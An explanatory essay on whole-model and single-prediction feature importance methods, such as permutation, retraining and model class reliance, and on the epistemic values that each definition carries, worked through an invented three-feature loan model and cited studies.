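# Feature importance for a whole model and for a single prediction: what each definition assumes and what values it carries

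## What are feature importance and epistemic values?

Feature importance methods score how much each input to a machine learning model matters. A bank might use one to find out whether its credit model depends mainly on income, and a hospital might use one to find out why a diagnostic model flagged a particular patient. "Matters" can be defined precisely in several ways, and different definitions can rank the same inputs differently. Choosing a definition depends partly on what a person wants from an explanation. Philosophers of science call such preferences epistemic values, and they have argued for decades about how these differ from moral and political values.

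A model is a rule that turns inputs, called features, into an output, called a prediction. For example, a model might predict a credit score from features such as an applicant's income. A training algorithm picks the rule from a large set of candidates by trying them on past cases with known outcomes. It compares the candidates using a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) describes training as selecting the rule with the smallest average loss on those past cases. For numerical predictions, a common choice of loss is the squared error, so a miss of 3 points gives a loss of 9 and a miss of 10 points gives a loss of 100. The average over all cases is the mean squared error.

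A small loss shows that a model predicts well, but not how. Watson retells the case of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia better than competing models. Researchers found that it gave patients with asthma a low probability of dying, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to assign intensive-care beds would have wanted to know how the model used asthma.

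Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, define feature importance as "any quantitative assignment of importance or influence to each input feature" of a model learned from data. This broad definition leaves open what importance consists in. They add that some methods define it for a whole model, together with the way it was trained, and others for a single prediction. Whole-model importance, which the technical literature calls "global", measures how much a feature matters over a population. Single-prediction attribution, or "local" importance, measures how much a feature contributed to one output.

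Watson gives an example of why someone might need local feature importance. A model diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease. Jack has no outward symptoms, the treatment is dangerous, and the software company says only that the model is very accurate. A list of the features that matter most across all patients would not help much either. Jack and his doctor want to know, for example, that the model would no longer give this diagnosis if the heart rate in Jack's record were lower and everything else stayed the same.

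### A loan model with three features

A small invented example makes the difference easy to check. A lender scores applicants on three features, each of which is either 0 or 1. The feature x1 records a stable income and equals 1 for half of the applicants. The feature x2 is a second record of the same fact and always equals x1. The feature x3 records a recent bankruptcy. It equals 1 for one applicant in 100, and bankruptcy is equally common among people with and without a stable income. The model computes

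score = 60 + 10·x1 − 60·x3

and the true score, the one a lender with perfect knowledge would assign, follows the same formula. The model therefore makes no errors at all, and nobody can blame a disagreement about importance on a badly trained model. Among 1,000 typical applicants the scores fall out like this:

| Applicants | x1 | x2 | x3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 495 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| 495 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
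| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The feature that matters most across the lender's whole portfolio may not be the one that matters most for a single applicant. Across the portfolio, a stable income adds 10 points for each of 500 people, for a total of 5,000, and bankruptcy removes 60 points from each of ten people, for a total of 600. By this measure, income matters about eight times as much as bankruptcy. But five applicants have both a stable income and a bankruptcy. Each of them scores only 10, because the bankruptcy removed 60 points and income added just 10. A letter telling one of them that income is the lender's most important feature would be accurate about the portfolio but wouldn't explain their score.

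The portfolio answer, however, depends on how errors are averaged, even when the applicants and the formula stay the same. Suppose the lender lost both income records and had to credit every applicant with the average, 5 points. Every score would be off by 5. If the lender instead lost the bankruptcy records and deducted the average, 0.6 points, from everyone, 990 scores would be off by 0.6 and ten would be off by 59.4, for an average error of about 1.2. Income is more important by this measure. But bankruptcy is more important by mean squared error, which is 35.64 without the bankruptcy records and 25 without the income records, because squaring gives the ten large errors more weight.

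The model does not use x2, the duplicate record of x1, so changing x2 alone changes nobody's score. But a lender who had lost x1 could rebuild the model perfectly from x2, because it holds the same information. The importance of x2 is therefore zero if the question is about the formula, but not if it is about the information in the applicants' files.

### Epistemic values

The lender needs something other than arithmetic to decide whether to average the misses or their squares. Some of the candidates are epistemic values, which are qualities that people prize in knowledge or explanation. Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, describe them as the values that further scientific understanding, prediction and the gathering of knowledge. Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, uses a narrower sense, in which a value is epistemic only if it helps people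 reach the truth.

The best-known list of epistemic values comes from Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). Kuhn holds that a good scientific theory is accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with experiment and observation. It is consistent, both with itself and with accepted theories of related matters. It has broad scope, with consequences that extend well beyond the facts it was designed to explain. It is simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. And it is fruitful, leading to new findings.

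Kuhn thought that scientists share these standards but that the standards don't settle which theory to choose, partly because they are vague. Copernicus's sun-centred system, often called simpler than Ptolemy's earth-centred one, was simpler only in that it needed one circle per planet rather than two to account for the rough pattern of the motions. Calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about the same work in both systems. Accuracy has a similar problem. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory, which held that burning releases a substance, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more. The lender faces a milder version of this problem, since the average miss and the mean squared error are both respectable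 measures of accuracy.

Two people can also agree on how well a theory does by each standard and still part ways. McMullin (1983), in *Values in Science*, separates judging how far a thing has some quality from judging how much that quality is worth. One can measure the speed of an antelope, or one can ask why speed should matter more than strength in an antelope. McMullin's scientific case is the quarrel between Bohr and Einstein over quantum theory. Bohr admitted that the theory was inconsistent with classical physics but gave this little weight beside its successful predictions. Einstein weighed the predictions less and the lack of coherence and simplicity more. (They also disagreed about what the world is like, so values were not the whole of it.)

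Moral and political values are usually distinguished from epistemic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Objectivity* groups them with personal, social and cultural values as "contextual" values, with examples including justice, equality and the conservation of nature. In the loan case, preferring a short explanation to a complete one would be epistemic, while wanting an explanation that helps rejected applicants contest the decision would be moral or political.

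Longino doubts this distinction. She contrasts Kuhn's list with one drawn from feminist writing about the sciences. Her list keeps agreement with observation and adds novelty, a readiness to treat different kinds of things as equally basic, and a preference for explanations in which causes act on one another. It also includes usefulness for human needs and the "diffusion of power", which favours research that people can take part in without rare expertise or costly equipment. Her strongest argument is about simplicity. Standard economics treats a household as a single actor with the interests of its head. This is simpler than a theory in which husbands, wives and children want different things, but it hides the conflicts between them. If both theories fit the data equally well, the standard theory's simplicity makes it more likely to be true only if there is reason to think the world is simple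 in that respect. Without such a reason, Longino argues, preferring the simpler theory serves a political purpose.

A value's presence on Kuhn's list is therefore not enough to show that it is not political. It doesn't follow that simplicity is always political, and Menon and Stegenga hold that the distinction is useful even if its boundary is vague.

### The value-free ideal

Much of the dispute concerns the value-free ideal, according to which the judgements by which scientists evaluate and accept results should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". The ideal allows epistemic values. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, takes this standard wording from the philosopher Heather Douglas, a critic of the ideal. Brown points out in *For Values in Science* that the ideal is a norm rather than a description, so evidence that scientists often fall short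 of it does not refute it.

In support of the value-free ideal, Menon and Stegenga mention that Soviet genetics was ruined after Trofim Lysenko rejected Mendelian inheritance on political grounds, and that it is unfair to let a few experts' values steer public policy unnoticed. Even so, Brown reports that nearly all philosophers who specialise in the question reject the ideal. Menon and Stegenga disagree with them. They grant for the sake of argument that a value-free science may be neither possible nor desirable, but maintain that scientists do better work by aiming at it anyway.

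### Where values can enter

"Science is value-laden" can mean several things, some of them nearly trivial. For example, few people dispute that practical interests influence which questions get asked. A lender worried about total losses asks about the portfolio, while a rejected applicant asks about one score. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) records the standard reply that such choices are "extra-scientific" because picking a problem is not part of the procedure for solving it.

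The role of values in choosing a definition is harder to dismiss. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova (2018) describes three conceptions of well-being that psychologists use: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life, and flourishing, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. The claim that long commutes lower well-being could be true under one conception and false under another. Alexandrova calls such claims "mixed" because they are empirical but contain a term whose definition presupposes a judgement about what is good. Ludwig, in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, argues that whether statements about intelligence or obesity are true likewise depends on how scientists define those categories, and that non-epistemic values often guide their definitions.

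Menon and Stegenga answer part of this well. If one researcher measures absolute poverty and another relative poverty, their results conflict only when both claim to have measured poverty itself. Similarly, for the lender, "income has the larger effect on the average miss" and "bankruptcy has the larger effect on the mean squared error" are both true. The two analysts appear to disagree when each writes "the most important feature" without naming the measure. But even analysts who label their results carefully have to choose which measure to report. Elliott observes that an economist who defines gross domestic product with great care has still decided to report it instead of the United Nations' Human Development Index. Whether a definition of feature importance is value-laden in the way a definition of well-being is remains a separate question, since preferring one measure of error over another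 need not be a moral choice. Hancox-Li and Kumar argue that popular methods do carry epistemic values, and that their makers and users often fail to acknowledge it.

Values can enter again when someone decides how much evidence is enough. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to judge that the evidence for it is sufficient. Rudner argued that this judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people rightly demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

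In the loan model, there is a 37 per cent chance that a random sample of 100 applicants includes nobody who has been bankrupt. An analyst who estimated whole-model importance only from a sample with no bankruptcies would give bankruptcy a score of zero. To reduce the chance of drawing such a sample below 5 per cent, the analyst needs about 300 applicants. A 5 per cent chance may be low enough for an internal summary, but surely not for assuring a regulator that bankruptcy plays no part in the scores.

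Rudner argued that even an analyst who only reports probabilities and lets others decide has accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probabilities are as reported. McMullin objected that Rudner had confused accepting a theory as the best supported with approving it as a basis for action, and that only the second requires weighing consequences. This objection has some force for theoretical physics but less for feature importance, where, as Hancox-Li and Kumar note, much of an explanation's worth lies in its practical use.

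## What makes a feature important to a whole model?

Most whole-model scores start from the idea that a feature matters if predictions get worse without it. The analyst measures the average loss with the feature, measures it again without the feature, and subtracts:

importance = average loss without the feature − average loss with it

A formula that takes three inputs can't produce a score from two, so an analyst can't simply leave a feature out. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways around this. An analyst can scramble the feature's values, train a new model without the feature, or average the model's output over the values that the feature might have had. The first two give the two best-known importance scores, permutation importance and retraining importance. Whole-model versions of the Shapley value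 usually use the third.

### Permutation importance

Scrambling requires the least computation of the options. The analyst records a trained model's average loss on a table of cases with known outcomes, then shuffles one column, so that each case receives the value of some randomly chosen case, and leaves the other columns and the outcomes alone. The same model then makes predictions from the altered table, and the rise in average loss is the feature's permutation importance.

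Leo Breiman proposed this in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a definition that works for any model. It involves two people, a and b, drawn independently from the population:

switched loss = E[L(Y_b, f(x_a, z_b))]

original loss = E[L(Y_b, f(x_b, z_b))]

Here x is the feature being assessed, z is all the other features, Y is the outcome, f is the model, L is the loss and E is the average over all such draws. Person b keeps their own outcome and other features but receives person a's value of x. Permutation importance is the loss after this switch minus the original loss. Both losses use the same fixed model.

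Fisher and colleagues mostly divide the two losses instead of subtracting them, so a score of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. This would not work for the loan model, because its original loss is zero. Dividing instead of subtracting doesn't change how features rank within one model, since the original loss is the same for every feature.

In the loan model, two random applicants have different values of x1 half the time, and swapping those values gives an error of 10 in the score. Under squared error, the permutation importance of x1 is therefore half of 100, or 50. Two random applicants differ on bankruptcy (x3) with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, and swapping those values gives an error of 60, so the importance of x3 is 0.0198 × 3,600 = 71.28. The importance of x2 is 0 because the formula does not use x2.

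A single shuffle only approximates these figures. Among 1,000 typical applicants, about nine shuffles in ten move all ten bankruptcies to people who had none, which gives x3 a score of 72. If one bankruptcy goes to someone who already had one, the score is 64.8. Analysts can repeat the shuffle and average the results, or use every possible pair of cases, as Fisher and colleagues do.

Shuffling x1 also creates applicants whose two income records contradict each other, which never happens in the real data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) object to permutation importance for this reason in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.

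### Retraining importance

To calculate retraining importance, the analyst deletes the column, runs the same training algorithm on what remains and compares the new model with the old one:

retraining importance of feature j = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except j, and f₋ⱼ is a new model trained on them with the same algorithm, settings and training cases as the original model. This method is called LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". It requires one extra round of training for every feature, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

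The retraining importance of x1 and of x2 is 0, because each can replace the other. For x3 under squared error it is 35.64, the mean squared error of the lender who lost the bankruptcy records. A lender who read these scores one at a time might conclude that neither income record matters and delete both, which would raise the loss by 25. An analyst can catch such cases by removing features in groups.

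Redundancy explains why x1 drops from 50 to 0, but not why x3 drops from 71.28 to exactly half that. A retrained model replaces the missing bankruptcy record with the average, which is a sensible guess. After a shuffle, the original model uses a specific record that is often wrong. Shuffling can therefore make predictions worse than having no information. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for these methods, gives an example using R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that predicts the average for everyone. Shuffling the strongest feature in the example lowers R² by 1.62, which leaves it below 0.

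An analyst can also start with no features, add one, and measure how much the loss falls. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) lists this "bivariate" score beside the "ablation" score, which removes a feature from the full set. With no features, the loan model's lowest squared loss is 60.64. Adding x3 alone lowers it by 35.64. Adding either income record alone, x1 or x2, lowers it by 25, even though each adds nothing once the lender has the other.

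Conversely, a feature can be useful only in combination with another. Ewald and colleagues describe an outcome that equals 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features equals 1. Neither feature predicts the outcome on its own, but together they determine it. Adding either one to a model with no features therefore doesn't improve its predictions, but removing either one from a model that uses both makes the predictions no better than if it used neither.

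### The lowest achievable loss

Retraining importance depends on the training algorithm. A poor algorithm might fail to use x2 when x1 is missing, and x1 would then look irreplaceable. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, avoid this by comparing the best possible prediction rules instead of the rules that some algorithm happens to find. Let V(f, P) measure how well rule f predicts in population P, with higher values for better predictions. Let f₀ be the best rule that uses all the features, and f₀,ₛ the best rule that does without the features in set s. The importance of s is

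ψ(s) = V(f₀, P) − V(f₀,ₛ, P)

This definition removes the information in s but keeps the population and the performance measure fixed. The resulting importance is never negative, because the best rule can ignore a useless feature, but a retraining score can be, because real algorithms sometimes do better with fewer features.

The loan model is the best possible rule, so its population importance under squared error matches its retraining importance. As a share of the variation in scores, bankruptcy has an importance of 0.59. The two income records have an importance of 0.41 together but 0 each, so moving from an algorithm to the whole population does not solve the problem of duplicates.

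Nobody knows the best rule in practice, so Williamson and colleagues estimate it by training flexible models with and without the features in question. This is the same procedure as retraining importance, but it is used to estimate a different quantity. They used the method to study which features of HIV-1 proteins help predict whether the virus resists an antibody.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define nearly the same quantity as how much removing a feature raises the lowest loss that a given class of models can achieve. They say that it is relative to the population, the class of models and the loss. The class matters in the example with two yes-or-no features. If any rule is allowed, removing either feature raises the lowest squared loss from 0 to 0.25. If the rule can only add up a separate effect for each feature, its best prediction is always one-half, and both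 features have an importance of zero.

### Impurity in decision trees

Decision trees have a score of their own. A tree divides the training cases into groups by a series of splits, such as "bankrupt or not", and predicts the average outcome of the group that a new case falls into. At each step the algorithm chooses the split that most reduces the impurity of the groups. For numerical outcomes, impurity usually means the variance within a group. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) divides almost all importance scores for trees into permutation scores and "split-improvement" scores, which add up these reductions:

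impurity importance of x = sum, over all splits on x, of (share of cases reaching the split) × (impurity before the split − average impurity after it)

The variance of the loan scores is 60.64. Splitting on x3 reduces it to 25, and splitting on either income record reduces it to 35.64. The algorithm therefore splits on x3 (bankruptcy) first, which gives x3 a score of 35.64. It then splits on an income record, which removes the remaining 25. Because x1 and x2 are tied, an arbitrary detail such as column order may decide which one receives the 25. In a forest of trees that break ties at random, each would average 12.5.

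Impurity importance is calculated from how the tree was built, usually on the training cases, without removing any feature. A feature can therefore score well by chance. An application number, for example, differs for every applicant and so offers many places to split, some of which will happen to reduce the variance. Ewald and colleagues recommend calculating loss-based scores on cases not used in training, partly because earlier experiments found that pure noise could look important on the training data.

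### How the loss changes the ranking

Under absolute error, the permutation importance is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for income (x1) and 0.0198 × 60 = 1.188 for bankruptcy (x3). Income is now about four times as important as bankruptcy, although the formula, the applicants and the shuffling are the same as before. Squaring the errors puts the rarer feature first, as it did with the lender's lost records.

| Score in the loan model | x1 | x2 | x3 |
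|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, squared error | 50 | 0 | 71.28 |
| Permutation, absolute error | 5 | 0 | 1.188 |
| Retraining, squared error | 0 | 0 | 35.64 |
| Retraining, absolute error | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| One feature alone, squared error | 25 | 25 | 35.64 |
| Tree impurity, ties broken at random | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.64 |

The retraining score of 0.6 assumes that the lender trains the new model to minimise absolute error. The best the model can then do is deduct nothing from anyone and be wrong by 60 points about one applicant in 100. If the lender trained the new model on squared error and used absolute error only to evaluate it, the score would be 1.188. The choice of loss can therefore affect the score in both training and evaluation.

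Some changes of loss leave the ranking of features the same. Burk and colleagues note that root mean squared error gives the same ranking as mean squared error, because taking a square root never changes which of two numbers is larger. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026) report in *AICO* that changing the loss generally preserves their method's rankings too. AICO replaces a feature's value with a reference value, such as the feature's average, records how much the loss rises for each case, and uses the median rise as the feature's importance. They tested it on a neural network with 19 features, 12 of which affected the outcome, and the results held up when they replaced squared error with absolute error.

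This result is weaker evidence about permutation importance than it might seem, because AICO uses medians. If a model makes no errors to begin with, the squared loss for each case is the square of its absolute loss. Squaring doesn't change which case is in the middle, so the medians of two features stay in the same order. The network in the experiment was close to this, since it explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. Squaring can change the order of averages, though, as the loan model shows.

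The measure of performance also matters when a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores at least 50, and a model has to predict approval. Only bankruptcy, x3, now affects the outcome. Without x3, the best model predicts that everyone will be approved and is right 99 per cent of the time, so x3's importance measured by accuracy is 0.01. Another common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen approved applicant gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen refused one, with ties counting as half. Without x3, this falls from 1 to 0.5. A third measure, deviance, compares the predicted probabilities with those of a model that has no features, and it falls from 1 to 0. Williamson and colleagues include all three measures in their framework and leave the choice to the analyst. Bankruptcy is the only important feature on all three, but a reader who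 saw just one of the numbers could easily think it was trivial or that it was all that mattered.

### Populations, outcomes and performance

All the loss-based scores average over a population, so the ranking of features can depend on the population used. If one applicant in 200 had been bankrupt instead of one in 100, the permutation importance of x3 under squared error would be 35.82, below the 50 for x1. x3 ranks above x1 only when the bankruptcy rate is above about 0.7 per cent. A lender could use the same formula in two towns and correctly report that bankruptcy is the most important feature in one and income in the other.

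The scores also require known outcomes. The loan model's data includes everyone's true score, but a real lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. It can calculate permutation importance for its past borrowers, who may differ from its applicants. Ewald and colleagues mention several measures that need no outcomes because they are based only on how much the model's predictions vary with a feature. They treat these separately because such measures describe the model and not necessarily the world.

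The two approaches can disagree sharply about a bad feature. Suppose the lender adds a fourth feature that gives 20 extra points to people born in the first half of the year, who are half of all applicants, even though birth month is unrelated to anyone's true score. The model now has a squared loss of 200. Shuffling birth months changes who gets the extra points, but half of all applicants still get 20 points they shouldn't, so the loss stays at 200 and the permutation importance is 0. Retraining without the feature removes the error and gives an importance score of −200. But birth month changes half of all applicants' scores by 20 points, twice the effect of a stable income.

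An importance score of zero for birth month is correct if importance means contribution to predictive performance, which loss-based scores measure. It would mislead an applicant born in October who wants to know what affected their own score. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish functional relevance from risk-based relevance, and birth month has only the former. A feature has functional relevance if changing it changes the model's output, and risk-based relevance if leaving it out makes the best achievable predictions worse.

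### Features that matter to few people

Averaging can make a feature look minor even though it decides the outcome for some people. Bankruptcy's importance of 1.188 under absolute error comes from an error of 60 points for about 20 applicants in 1,000 and no error for the other 980. Even squared error can make a very rare feature look minor. A fraud flag that lowered the score of one applicant in 10,000 by 60 points would have a permutation importance of 0.72 under squared error, compared with 50 for income.

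Restricting the population to the people affected does not help. If the lender shuffles the bankruptcy records only among bankrupt applicants, who all have the same record, nothing changes and the importance of x3 is zero. Looking at the losses case by case is more informative, and Burk and colleagues' software can report them for many measures.

A median can ignore nearly half of the cases, but how this affects AICO's result depends on the reference value. Replacing income (x1) with its average, 0.5, raises the squared loss by 25 for every applicant, so the median is 25. Replacing bankruptcy (x3) with its average, 0.01, raises the loss by 0.36 for 990 applicants and by about 3,528 for the other ten, so the median is 0.36. But the method's default for a yes-or-no feature is to switch it to the opposite value. Switching bankruptcy puts every applicant's score off by 60 points, so its median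 is 3,600, compared with 100 for income. Giesecke and colleagues found that changing the reference value in this way made little difference in their experiments, but the only yes-or-no feature in those experiments equalled 1 in about half the cases, so they did not test a rare one.

### What an analyst can infer from a score

Scientists often calculate these scores to learn about the world and not just about a model. Ewald and colleagues distinguish two questions scientists might have, and no single score can answer both. The first is whether a feature is associated with the outcome when considered alone, and the second is whether it adds information not already in the other features. A doctor might ask the first question to find out which blood measurements are related to a disease, and the second to find out whether a test is worth doing when the results of the others are already in.

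A permutation score above zero does not establish either. Ewald and colleagues prove this with a model that subtracts one copy of an irrelevant feature from another. The copies cancel out, so the feature has no effect on the predictions until someone shuffles one copy. They also trained a linear model on simulated data with two nearly identical features, neither related to the outcome. The model included the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, and permutation importance rated both features as relevant. A score of zero also does not show that a feature is unrelated to the outcome. In the loan model, x2 has a permutation score of zero even though it predicts the true score as well as x1 does.

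Retraining importance supports firmer conclusions. If both models are the best possible under squared error, a score above zero shows that the feature adds information beyond the other features, but a score of zero does not show that it adds none. Suppose the self-employed repay the same amount as other people on average, but less predictably. Knowing who is self-employed would tell the lender something about risk, but it would not change the best prediction under squared error, so the retraining score would be zero. Under cross-entropy, a loss used for predicted probabilities, a score of zero does imply that the feature adds nothing. Both results assume the best possible models, and Ewald and colleagues concede that it is virtually impossible to be certain that a model is the best possible.

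The guide's main example is a random forest, trained on 731 days of data, that predicts daily bicycle rentals from 12 features. Permutation and retraining importance both place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since records began among the top six features, but in different orders. Ewald and colleagues conclude that the features with retraining scores above zero add information to the others. They do not draw this conclusion from high permutation scores, because those may reflect information that several features share.

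Scores calculated from a sample are also uncertain. About 13 per cent of random samples of 1,000 loan applicants would include six or fewer bankruptcies, and in those samples income would outrank bankruptcy even under squared error. A confidence interval shows how much a score might vary, but an analyst has to decide whether it describes one trained model, the algorithm that trained it, or the process that generated the data. To calculate an interval for the algorithm, Burk and colleagues' software trains models on many random subsets of the data. The subsets overlap, which makes the scores look more consistent than they are, so the software can apply a correction that widens the intervals.

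Their examples show why a statistically significant score may not mean much. They simulated an outcome equal to 2A + C plus noise. Feature B is strongly correlated with A but has no effect of its own, and feature D is unrelated to everything. In one analysis with corrected intervals, the permutation score of B was only 0.001, compared with 1.62 for A, but it was significant (p = 0.004). In another, the retraining score of D was 0.004, with a p-value below 10⁻³². D carries no information about the outcome, so this result must come from the way the models were trained. This may be because a random forest chooses each split from a random selection of columns, so removing even a useless column changes how the trees grow.

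As a partial remedy, Williamson and colleagues propose testing whether importance exceeds a threshold that matters in practice, rather than zero, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant with enough data. The usual formulas for confidence intervals also break down when the true importance is exactly zero, the lowest value population importance can take. They solve this by estimating the performance of the full and reduced models on separate parts of the data. Their method does not set the threshold, and they write that whether a loss of predictive performance is large enough to matter depends on the context.

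None of these scores shows what would happen if somebody changed a feature. Ewald and colleagues give the example of symptoms, which may be excellent predictors of a disease even though treating them does not cure it.

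## Does importance belong to one trained model or to the training procedure?

Permutation importance describes one trained model. Retraining importance compares two models from the same algorithm, so Fisher and colleagues call it "algorithm reliance" and warn that it doesn't measure how much either model relies on the feature. The difference matters partly because many models can predict about equally well while relying on different features.

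Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that Breiman was criticising statisticians' habit at the time of fitting a simple model and treating its weights as facts about the world. Breiman imagined two statisticians fitting different models to the same data. Both models pass the standard checks but give different pictures of how nature produced the data, and the checks can't show which is right.

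The lender could run into this with the loan model. Replacing 10·x1 with 10·x2, or with 5·x1 + 5·x2, would change no real applicant's score, because the two income records always agree. The importance scores change a great deal:

| Income part of the formula | Permutation importance of x1 | Permutation importance of x2 | Score if x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and no bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10·x1 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
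| 10·x2 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 5·x1 + 5·x2 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 65 |

The figures are easy to check with a formula from *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025). In a linear model, permutation importance under squared error is about twice the squared weight times the feature's variance. The variance of x1 is 0.25, so a weight of 5 gives an importance of about 2 × 25 × 0.25 = 12.5.

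The three versions differ only for applicants whose income records contradict each other, so something other than accuracy has to determine which version the training algorithm produces. For example, if the algorithm adds a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, it will produce the version with weights of 5 and 5, because 5² + 5² is less than 10².

Duplicate features are only one cause of the effect. Rudin emphasises noise, which is variation in the outcome that the features don't determine. Noise leaves a larger share of models looking about equally good. Rudin's team found that complex methods predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York no better than logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. The number of good models varies between problems. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) lists how many near-optimal decision trees a search found for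 various datasets, and the counts range from one to more than 3.5 million.

### Model class reliance

An analyst who doesn't want to depend on one model can report a feature's importance across all the good ones. Fisher and colleagues start with a class of models F, such as all linear models, and a reference model whose loss sets the standard. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that standard:

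R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

Model class reliance is the range of a feature's permutation importance over this set, from the model that relies on the feature least to the one that relies on it most.

Suppose the class contains all versions of the loan formula with non-negative weights on the two income records, and ε is zero. The two weights must then sum to 10. A weight of w on x1 gives it an importance of 0.5·w², so the importance of x1 ranges from 0 to 50, as does that of x2. The importance of bankruptcy is always 71.28, because every perfect model deducts 60 points for it.

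Fisher and colleagues explain that if the top of a feature's range is low, an analyst can discard the feature with little loss, and if the bottom is high, every good model in the class must rely on it. The range for x1 supports neither conclusion. Income is still important to every model in the set, since shuffling the two records together, as a pair, gives 50 for each model, and the good models differ only in which record they use.

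The range doesn't depend on the training algorithm, and Fisher and colleagues hope that it reflects the prediction problem more than an analyst's decisions. But the analyst still has to choose the class of models and the error tolerance. If the class allows negative weights, it includes 20·x1 − 10·x2, which scores every real applicant correctly and gives x1 an importance of 200. Larger weights would raise this importance without limit. If the weights stay non-negative but the analyst accepts a mean squared error of up to 1, the range for x1 grows to 0–60 and the range for bankruptcy becomes roughly 59–83.

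Importance also depends on the model class in real data. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares a set of good decision trees with a set drawn from several kinds of model. One feature's relative importance was near zero or near one in most of the trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models in the mixed set.

Model class reliance is especially useful when outsiders can't examine a model that affects people. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They studied models that predicted COMPAS scores fairly well and concluded that race, sex and unmeasured stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their good models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did, which nobody outside the company could check.

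### Removing the most important genes

The lender can handle duplicate records by grouping them, but only because it knows which records are duplicates. *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2020) describes a case in which nobody could have known what to group. The data contained activity measurements for 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of whom had prostate cancer. Efron trained a random forest on half of the men. It used 348 of the genes and made one error on the other 51 men.

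Efron then removed the highest-ranked gene and trained a new forest, which made no errors. Removing the top five genes led to three errors, the top ten to one, and the top 160 to two. With all 348 genes gone, the new forest made no errors. It relied on 364 other genes, and after Efron removed those too, the next forest made one error.

The small changes in these counts mean little, because when Efron split the men at random 100 times and trained on all the genes, the number of errors ranged from 0 to 7 and was most often 2. But the experiment does show that a gene's high rank in one forest is no evidence that accurate prediction requires it. Efron's explanation is that a great many genes are weakly related to the cancer and different combinations of them predict it almost equally well.

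Efron argued more broadly that prediction is easier than attribution, by which he meant identifying the individual predictors that matter, not explaining single predictions. In an idealised version of the gene study, accurate prediction is possible if the number of informative genes grows with the square root of the number of useless ones, but identifying the informative genes requires their number to grow in proportion to the number of useless ones. An algorithm can predict well by combining many weak signals, while attribution requires individually strong ones.

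Even the forest's accuracy may have been temporary. When Efron trained it on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested it on the rest, it made 12 errors instead of one. He suspected that the researchers had enrolled the men in ID order and that their methods had changed slightly along the way. If so, a set of models that is good for the early men might not be good for the later ones.

### Same predictions, different explanations

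Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how much explanations differ between models that give the same answer. The study used 24 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, in areas such as credit, medicine and criminal justice. Thackshanaramana trained four models based on decision trees and one logistic regression on each dataset, three times with different random seeds. The study compared explanations only for test cases that all five models labelled the same way, which were 68 per cent of cases on average.

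For each of these cases, Thackshanaramana ranked the features with SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the features, and then compared two models' rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 in the 56,106 comparisons between two tree-based models and 0.42 in the 37,404 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

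In a dataset about incomes, some people were put in the same income group by both XGBoost, a tree-based model, and logistic regression. The main factors for these people tended to be marital status, relationship and occupation in XGBoost, but education, sex and age in the logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore raise a concern about one model and not the other.

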